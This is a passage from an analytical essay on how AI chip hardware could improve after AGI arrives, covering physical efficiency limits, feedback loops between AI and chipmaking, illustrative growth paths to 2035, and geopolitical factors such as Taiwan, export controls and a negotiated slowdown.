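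Cooling doesn't get around Landauer's limit either. Erasing a bit at 4 kelvins releases 75 times less heat than at 300, but running the refrigerator uses up all the energy saved. Superconducting wires would still save energy on moving data. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* dismisses superconducting chips because their parts are larger than ordinary ones and past attempts have failed. Researchers have made working superconducting circuits, but dense memory remains a problem. A commercial version would need production lines for superconducting metals such as niobium.

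**Reversible computing** avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information. Each step keeps enough information to run backwards, so the machine can recover the energy it put in. Even ordinary transistors can recover part of it if the circuit charges them gradually. When the charging time t is long, the loss is approximately:

energy lost = (RC / t) × CV²

R is the resistance of the circuit. Making each step ten times slower cuts this loss by a factor of ten, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits. That is a poor trade when chips are scarcer than electricity, as they could well be just after AGI. Splitting Infinity predicts that reversible computing will be more useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

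Researchers have built small circuits that recover some of their energy, but nothing close to a competitive AI processor. Existing fabs could make the transistors. The main difficulty is the design, because signals must arrive at exactly the right times and leakage adds up when each step is slow.

### Could a replacement arrive soon enough?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are much more pessimistic than Forethought. Sanders studied possible replacements for the transistor during a physics PhD and later worked at OpenAI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computing per dollar to improve 10- to 100-fold in 15 years. They gave a 48% chance of a roughly 100-fold improvement within 20 years, and only an 8% chance of a 1,000-fold improvement.

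Their forecast starts from the improvement between Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Operations per second rose 3.2-fold, which came from multiplying three gains: about 50% from denser transistors, 40% from a faster clock and 50% from better design, which does more with each transistor. They expected density gains to keep shrinking. They also thought the clock couldn't get much faster, because heat has kept processors between 1 and 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s. Better design was the most promising of the three, but even at its recent pace it would add less than a tenfold gain in 15 years.

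They gave a new technology a 0.3% chance of taking over in time, multiplying a 20% chance that someone invents a better device by about 2035, a 5% chance that it is more than ten times better, and a 30% chance that manufacturers can then scale it up. They supported this by citing how long past improvements took to reach mass production.

| Improvement | First prototype or major investment | Mass production | Years |
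|---|---|---|---|
| Strained silicon, which lets electrons move faster | 1991 | 2003 | about 12 |
| Immersion lithography, which prints through water | 1989 | 2007 | about 18 |
| Tri-gate transistors | 1987 | 2011 | about 24 |
| EUV lithography | early 1990s | 2020 | about 25 |
| Gate on all sides of the channel | 1988 | 2022 | about 34 |
| Hafnium oxide insulation | 1967 | 2007 | about 40 |

They argue that AI researchers would face the same obstacles as human researchers. A new kind of chip needs years of manufacturing experience, new software and customers willing to rely on it. Sales of silicon transistors funded their development at every stage, but nobody would buy a new device that was worse than today's chips, so investors would have to fund it until it caught up.

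The two sides disagree less about physics than they appear to, because they estimate different quantities. Forethought estimates how many operations a chip could eventually do per joule, without giving a date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast how many operations a dollar will buy by a particular year. The top of their likely range, 100-fold, matches Forethought's limit for current technology. The two sides differ mainly on whether anything beyond that technology could arrive within a couple of decades, and on how much AI would speed it up.

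Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a good case that a replacement won't arrive in the first few years. The historical delays they cite are less convincing as a guide to what AGI could do. Chipmakers didn't need hafnium oxide while ordinary silicon dioxide still worked, so nobody spent 40 years trying to get it into production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect any successor to exist in a laboratory already, so AGI could start from a prototype.

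The requirement that a new device be ten times better may also be too strict. Sanders's favourite candidate is the tunnel transistor, in which electrons pass through the energy barrier instead of over it. It can cut its current tenfold with a voltage change of less than 60 millivolts, and it could use the same manufacturing process as ordinary transistors. If so, chipmakers could adopt it for only a twofold gain, as they have adopted other new transistors.

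Price-performance has also grown faster since 2023 than they extrapolated, at 49% a year instead of about 27%. If that rate lasted for 15 years, price-performance would improve 400-fold. Cheaper manufacturing could provide some of that gain, but a gain that large would probably also require chips close to the energy limit for current technology.

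## How could the years after AGI unfold?

On current trends, chips in 2030 will still be 30 to 70 times less efficient than the limit for their kind of technology. The pace of progress in the first few years after AGI would therefore depend less on physical limits than on how long it takes to use better AI to make better chips, and to use those chips to make better AI.

### Three feedback loops

Forethought adds a software loop to the loops for chip technology (AI research improves chips) and chip production (robots build more fabs). In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train models and to use trained ones, and the improved AI then finds more.

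In each loop, an improvement takes time to help with the next one. A new leading AI model takes about three months to train, although developers can make smaller changes to an existing model in days. A better chip takes many months because a fab has to adopt the design and then make enough chips to matter, and building more fabs takes years.

The loops would probably start in the same order, with software research first, then chip research, then chip production. AI companies can use detailed records of their own researchers' work to train AI to do software research, and a computer can often check the results. Chip research involves a wider range of tasks, the people who know how to do them mostly work outside AI companies, and many of the experiments need real wafers. Chip production also needs capable robots. A company that wants faster AI progress also has good reason to automate software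 research first, because it brings results soonest.

AGI as defined here could do chip research from the day it arrived, so the software and chip technology loops might start together in 2030. Software would still advance faster, because AI companies could train several new generations of models before the first AGI-designed chips came out in large numbers.

Forethought also estimates the chance that each loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last.

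| Loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance when combined with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | about 50% | |
| Chip technology | many months | about 65% | about 75% |
| Chip production | years | about 80% | about 90% |

If the chances in the third column were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one of the first two loops is strong enough, and a 96.5% chance that at least one of the three is. The combined estimates are lower, which makes sense if one problem, such as a shortage of experiments, could weaken several loops at once.

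The software figure has some independent support. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI research many times with different assumptions and found a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of the runs. For this to happen, AI had to take over new research tasks quickly enough, and the computing needed for each task had to fall quickly enough. The second condition was usually harder to meet. In the central estimate, doubling the research effort led to 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely above the 1 needed for acceleration.

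Tadepalli held the number of chips fixed because hardware is unlikely to become part of the feedback loop on such short timescales. But the AI workforce in the model equals efficiency multiplied by computing power, so extra chips would increase the quantity most likely to fall short. This is a good reason to think acceleration will become more likely once chips start improving too.

All of Forethought's percentages leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, and none is tied to a date. Chips could improve at an ordinary pace until 2035 even if all three loops eventually produced accelerating progress.

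### Why the length of a loop matters

Some models of self-improving AI predict growth that accelerates until it becomes infinite on a particular date. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally, but if such a model were accurate for long enough, most of the progress would come suddenly at the end.

In August 2026 the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, showed that this result depends heavily on treating improvement as continuous. Suppose A measures how good AI is at research, and that it improves at a rate of A² a year:

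dA/dt = A²

If A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity after exactly one year. Now suppose the improvement arrives in steps, with AI gaining A² each time it completes the loop:

new A = A + A²

If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806. If each trip around the loop takes a year, AI is 1,806 times better after four years and unimaginably better after ten. But A never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of trips fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

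The time one trip takes is called the generation time. Ord proved that growth in steps can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, and does so fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed. AI researchers running on them can then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

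2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Even if each trip is shorter than the last, there may be no asymptote. If the trips took 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, their total time would grow without limit.

Real chips would stop following Solomonoff's example after the first few doublings, because a fab can't process a wafer in an arbitrarily short time. The table shows the effect of a minimum trip time. It assumes that each trip doubles chip performance, that the first takes two years, and that each later trip takes half as long as the one before, down to the minimum.

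| Shortest possible trip | Trips completed in five years | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 12 months | 4 | 16 times |
| 6 months | 6 | 64 times |
| 3 months | 9 | 512 times |
| No minimum | infinitely many after four years | unlimited |

With AGI, a new chip design for an existing manufacturing process might take 6 to 12 months to go from tape-out to most of its output (the second and third rows). A new manufacturing process might take two and a half to four and a half years, so the industry could complete only one or two trips around this feedback loop by 2035. Ord places developing a successor to EUV lithography among the slowest AI feedback loops, at decades per trip.

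Companies can release new products more often by working on several at once, as TSMC does with its processes, but this doesn't shorten the generation time. A design team that starts work in 2031 can't use AI running on chips that won't exist until 2032.

A slow loop can still produce fast progress if each trip around the loop improves chips a lot. A two-year trip that makes chips four times as good gives the same average rate of progress as one-year trips that each make them twice as good. Progress could even keep accelerating with trips of a fixed length, if each trip brought a larger percentage improvement than the last. Ord considers this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, much more likely than growth that would reach infinity in a finite time.

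If the generation time reached a minimum and each generation brought the same percentage improvement, growth would settle at a steady rate, well above the old one, until the technology approached a limit. For chips, this phase might be short. If they doubled in performance every six months, room for a 30- to 70-fold improvement would run out in about three years.

### What if software improves explosively first?

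Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Their analysis covers only software, because hardware improvements typically depend on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles" and because AI is rapidly getting better at software research in particular. If their central estimates held and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

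If full automation came at the start of 2030, those 18 months would end in mid-2031. AI would be far more capable by then, but the fabs would be almost the same. They might be making their first large batches of chips designed by AGI, but they would still be using manufacturing processes that people had mostly developed. ASML would have planned nearly all their EUV machines before AGI arrived.

How much AGI could achieve in chip research depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. If research needs both and neither can easily replace the other, a thousand times as much thinking might only double the amount of useful chip research. That calculation treats a more capable AI as many copies of an ordinary researcher, which could be misleading. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who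 led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An exceptional chip researcher might likewise find a way to avoid an experiment that a thousand ordinary researchers would want to run.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that when physical experiments are scarce and thinking is abundant, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the best experiments and analysing them. People could also run more experiments under AI direction until robots were ready to do the work.

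These arguments are more convincing for research than for production. An AI that understood etching perfectly could develop a new process with far fewer test wafers, and might take less than the two and a half years that seems possible with ordinary AGI. But ASML's suppliers would still need to build plants before they could make many more mirrors. The AI might design a machine that didn't need these mirrors, but someone would have to build the first one and get it working.

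Very rapid improvement in AI software could raise or lower demand for chips. If each chip could do a thousand times as much useful work, companies would need far fewer chips for the jobs AI already did. Demand would fall unless they found enough new work for AI. Better software has made chips more valuable so far, as the rising price of renting an H100 showed, but software has never improved a thousandfold in a year or two. Chipmakers unsure which way demand would go might hesitate to order fabs that would open in 2033.

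### Three paths from 2030 to 2035

The supply of new computing each year depends on two quantities:

growth in new computing = growth in chips made × growth in computing per chip

The three paths below combine them in different ways. They assume that AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and that chipmakers have about 755 EUV machines at the end of that year. "Chips made" means chips of a fixed size, so making larger chips doesn't count as an improvement in computing per chip. The paths also assume that memory and packaging grow as fast as the supply of processors, and that buyers want every chip.

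**Near the old trend.** AGI designs chips quickly, but experiments and machine makers hold progress to roughly its old rate. Chip production grows by 17% a year, the lower end of the Samsung engineer's estimate for a world with AGI. If EUV machines didn't get faster, ASML would have to raise its deliveries from 110 machines in 2030 to about 240 in 2035. Computing per chip grows by 35% a year, the historical rate that Dean (2025) used in *Compute Forecast* for the scenario *AI 2027*. Improvements get harder to find, and AGI's research does little more than make up for that.

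**Fast design, slow fab growth.** In this scenario, computing power per chip rises by 50% in 2031, when the first chips designed by AGI come out. It then doubles every year as improved manufacturing processes add to the gains from new designs. The number of chips made grows by 20% a year, which would require about 310 new EUV machines in 2035.

Doubling every year is a demanding assumption. If returns to research are about 3, the chip industry's accumulated research has to grow by 26% a year. If research output rises only with the square root of the amount of thinking, the AI workforce has to start at about 14 times the industry's previous research capacity and then grow by about 60% a year. The supply of new computing would grow much faster than that, so there would be enough chips to run the workforce. But five years of such progress would make chips 24 times better, which is close to the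 lower end of the range that physics allows for current technology.

**Self-expanding production.** This scenario has the same gains in computing per chip as the one with fast design and slow fabs, and differs only in production. The number of chips made grows by 20% a year in 2031 and 2032, while manufacturers build robots and the robots start expanding ASML's suppliers. Growth rises to 40% in 2033, 60% in 2034 and 80% in 2035. ASML's deliveries would have to more than double every year from 2033, reaching about 1,900 machines in 2035, though it could deliver fewer if each machine were faster.

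The figures in the table are illustrative, not forecasts. In each yearly entry, the first number is the growth in chips made and the second is the growth in computing per chip.

| Illustrative growth | Near the old trend | Fast design, slow fabs | Self-expanding production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 1.17 × 1.35 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 | 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 |
| 2032 | 1.17 × 1.35 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 |
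| 2033 | 1.17 × 1.35 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 |
| 2034 | 1.17 × 1.35 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 1.6 × 2 = 3.2 |
| 2035 | 1.17 × 1.35 = 1.6 | 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 | 1.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| Chips made in 2035, relative to 2030 | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 5.8 times |
| Computing per chip in 2035, relative to 2030 | 4.5 times | 24 times | 24 times |
| New computing in 2035, relative to 2030 | about 10 times | about 60 times | about 140 times |

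With fast design, new computing would reach ten times its 2030 level by 2033, rather than by 2035 as it would near the old trend. Robots would make little difference before 2034. Even with self-expanding production, new computing in 2033 would be 12 times its 2030 level instead of 10 times.

The result depends most on how fast chips improve. If computing per chip rose by 50% every year instead of doubling annually from 2032, fast design would produce a 19-fold increase by 2035 instead of a 60-fold one.

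Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That is faster than in any year in the table except 2035 with self-expanding production. But growth will probably have slowed by 2030, once AI has taken most of the chip production capacity that served phones and computers, so AGI's first effect could be to keep growth from slowing further.

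The supply of chips in 2030 could also be lower than EUV capacity would allow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in AI data-centre capacity will slow from about 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the total would reach about 370 gigawatts. At that rate, only about 75 gigawatts would be added in 2031, compared with the 130 to 245 gigawatts a year that EUV machines could support in 2030. The forecast assumes that memory and packaging will also limit output. If the forecast is right, the chip industry would be smaller when AGI arrived, but some unused EUV capacity could help it grow quickly at first.

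Investors could also slow the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it, partly because investors want to see returns before committing more. By this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would slip from around 2030 to around 2035. AGI could remove much of the doubt about returns, but larger projects would still take longer to build.

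A shortage of skilled workers is one limit that AGI would ease directly. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt think that because of this shortage, manufacturing is unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. The chips on any of these paths could perform far fewer operations than that by then. AGI could take over the engineers' work immediately, but technicians would still be needed until enough people had trained or robots were good enough to replace them.

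Electricity could also hold back self-expanding production. If growth started from 200 gigawatts of chips in 2030 and power use per chip stayed the same, the chips made in 2035 alone would need almost 1,200 gigawatts. That is close to the 1,350 gigawatts that Dean projected for all US power stations in 2027.

### What published scenarios assume about hardware

The three paths cover only hardware, so software progress could be slow or explosive in any of them. Forethought describes three scenarios that combine hardware and software progress.

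In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress. AI keeps improving at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until chip production starts to drive its own growth, and progress eventually becomes extremely fast. Hardware would probably stay near its old trend in the early 2030s, and chip production would probably not reach that point until after 2033.

In the bumpy scenario, AI software quickly becomes about 1,000 times more efficient and then levels off. That gain would equal 15 years of hardware growth at close to the old rate. Progress would then slow sharply because AI developers would have to wait for new chips and fabs. Fast chip design would make the slowdown milder, and self-expanding production could end it.

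In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, producing AI that can shorten the delays in chipmaking before software progress runs out. Chipmaking might then advance faster than even the fastest path in the table, in which robots don't raise chip production until 2033. This scenario depends on AI finding ways around physical delays, for which there is less evidence than for rapid software progress.

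*AI 2027* is a well-known scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, by the end of 2027. Its hardware assumptions, from a forecast by Dean, are surprisingly ordinary. AI chip production grows by 65% a year through 2027, and the chips' efficiency by 35%. After that, a wafer shortage slows production growth to about 25% a year. With the same efficiency gains, new computing would grow about 1.7-fold a year, only slightly faster than the old trend.

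Chip research by AI adds very little in *AI 2027*. The average chip made in 2027 is 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times without AI's help. The gain is small because AI companies use most of their automated researchers on software. Better software also provides most of the growth in the AI workforce, and by the end of 2027 the leading company can run a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed with 6% of its computing power. A small effect on chips makes sense in a scenario that ends before a new manufacturing process could reach volume production, but we can infer little from it about chips in 2032.

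The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in 2026 that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Its more detailed model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), forecasts how long AI will take to go from replacing a company's programmers to becoming superintelligent. The model includes growth in computing power but doesn't account for AI speeding up chip research or production.

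The group's forecasters adjust for this by judgement. One raised the chance that the transition takes less than three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out hardware and the automation of the wider economy. The same forecaster raised the chance that it takes less than a year only from 26% to 30%. Another wrote in the 2026 update that including hardware would make it quite unlikely for AI to take five years or more to go from replacing programmers to matching top experts at nearly everything.

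The table supports the idea that hardware matters more in slow transitions than in fast ones. Fast design would provide only 14% more new computing than the old trend in 2031, but 2.6 times as much by 2033 and six times as much by 2035.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, covers both hardware and software research. It assigns higher costs to rapid expansion because data centres and factories are hard to build quickly. However, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post notes that GATE is not presented as a good guide to the period after AI has taken over all AI research.

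Even the conservative case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the computing used to run AI doubles every year for a decade after AI matches human researchers, a 1,000-fold increase. Ten years near the old trend would increase the yearly supply of new computing only 100-fold. The conservative case therefore seems to require AI to speed up hardware progress, or AI companies to keep shifting computing from other uses to running AI.

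### Which countries and companies would gain?

The United States would start with a large lead. *Europe 2031* projects that in 2031 the country will have slightly less than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, measured by power use, with about 15% in China, 5% in Europe and 11% elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading AI companies are adding capacity faster than the industry as a whole, so a few companies control a growing share of it. OpenAI expected its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

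If hardware stayed near the old trend, the companies that already owned chips would gain most, along with the suppliers of whatever was scarcest. A software explosion would strengthen the chip owners further, because whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms could improve fastest. Forethought warns that power could end up concentrated in one country or even one company.

If chip design sped up while fabs still grew slowly, the gains would be spread among more countries. Improving AI would require new chips every year, so American AI companies would need the cooperation of suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany. Faster design could also shift profits within the industry. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing today, partly because few companies have equally good designers and software. If AGI could do the design and software work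 for anyone, Nvidia would lose some of its advantage, and its reserved manufacturing capacity might become more valuable than its designs. TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would still supply things that buyers couldn't get elsewhere.

Suppliers could also ask for more than money. In one scenario in Europe 2031, Europe uses its position in the supply chain to help raise its share of AI computing to 15%. About nine percentage points of the increase come from the United States and only 1.5 from China. The world's total stays the same because, while chipmakers are already producing nearly as much as they can, a country can gain computing quickly only if another country gets less.

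Self-expanding production would favour countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger role because they have a strong industrial base or looser rules on construction. It also thinks authoritarian governments may generally have an advantage. But the first new fabs would still need EUV machines, and ASML doesn't sell them to China. China might start with older technology and use robots to build its own supply chain. ASML would keep its bargaining power until somebody built a competing machine.

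### Taiwan, export controls and an agreed slowdown

A war over Taiwan could cancel out the gains from several years of faster chip design. Dean estimated in 2025 that TSMC had about 90% of the market for making AI processors, and most of its leading fabs are in Taiwan. If a war stopped 80% of the world's AI chip production at the end of 2031, the new computing capacity produced in 2032 would be 0.9 times its 2030 level instead of 4.3 times, even with fast design. If half the world's EUV machines were lost, ASML would need more than three years to replace them at its 2030 rate of output.

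*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes TSMC's engineers destroying their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Growth in computing then stalls until someone can build a replacement. The story is not evidence of how likely this is, but it illustrates that existing chips elsewhere would keep working, so software could continue to improve and the countries with the most chips would keep their lead. A blockade that left the fabs intact would do less lasting damage, since production could resume once supplies got through.

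Export controls would matter more if chips improved quickly. Dean expected China to make large numbers of AI chips by 2027, but with quality about three years behind Nvidia's. With a three-year lag, China's chips would be 2.5 times worse if chips improve by 35% a year, and eight times worse if they double every year. The lag could shrink if China also had AGI, because it could use AI to design chips that suited its older chipmaking machines.

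According to Europe 2031, China has about 11% of the world's AI computing capacity measured by electrical power, but only 5% measured by performance, because its chips are less efficient. Export controls on finished chips are hard to enforce, and in 2025 Dean expected smuggling to continue on a large scale. Controls on EUV machines are easier to enforce because the machines are enormous and only one company can supply them. The EUV controls would probably delay self-expanding production in China by years, but also give its government a strong reason to develop a replacement.

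Governments could also decide to slow AI down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments and auditors would track the main flows of chips and the largest data centres, and frontier training would pause or slow down. The slow, concentrated chip supply chain would make the plan easier to enforce, because inspectors can count EUV machines and visit leading fabs, and a country that broke the agreement would need years to build its own.

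The effect on chips would depend on what the agreement limited. If it slowed only the training of new AI models, chipmakers could keep expanding to meet demand for existing ones. If growth stayed near the old trend for ten years, the yearly supply of new computing would be about 100 times larger by 2040. Developers would have far more hardware when the limits ended, and AI could advance more suddenly than it would have in 2030. One forecaster behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* similarly raises the possibility that a later transition to superintelligence would be extremely fast because so much computing would have accumulated. Governments could reduce this risk by limiting chip production as well, or by lifting the limits on training gradually. Limiting production would mean giving up some of the benefits of existing AI.
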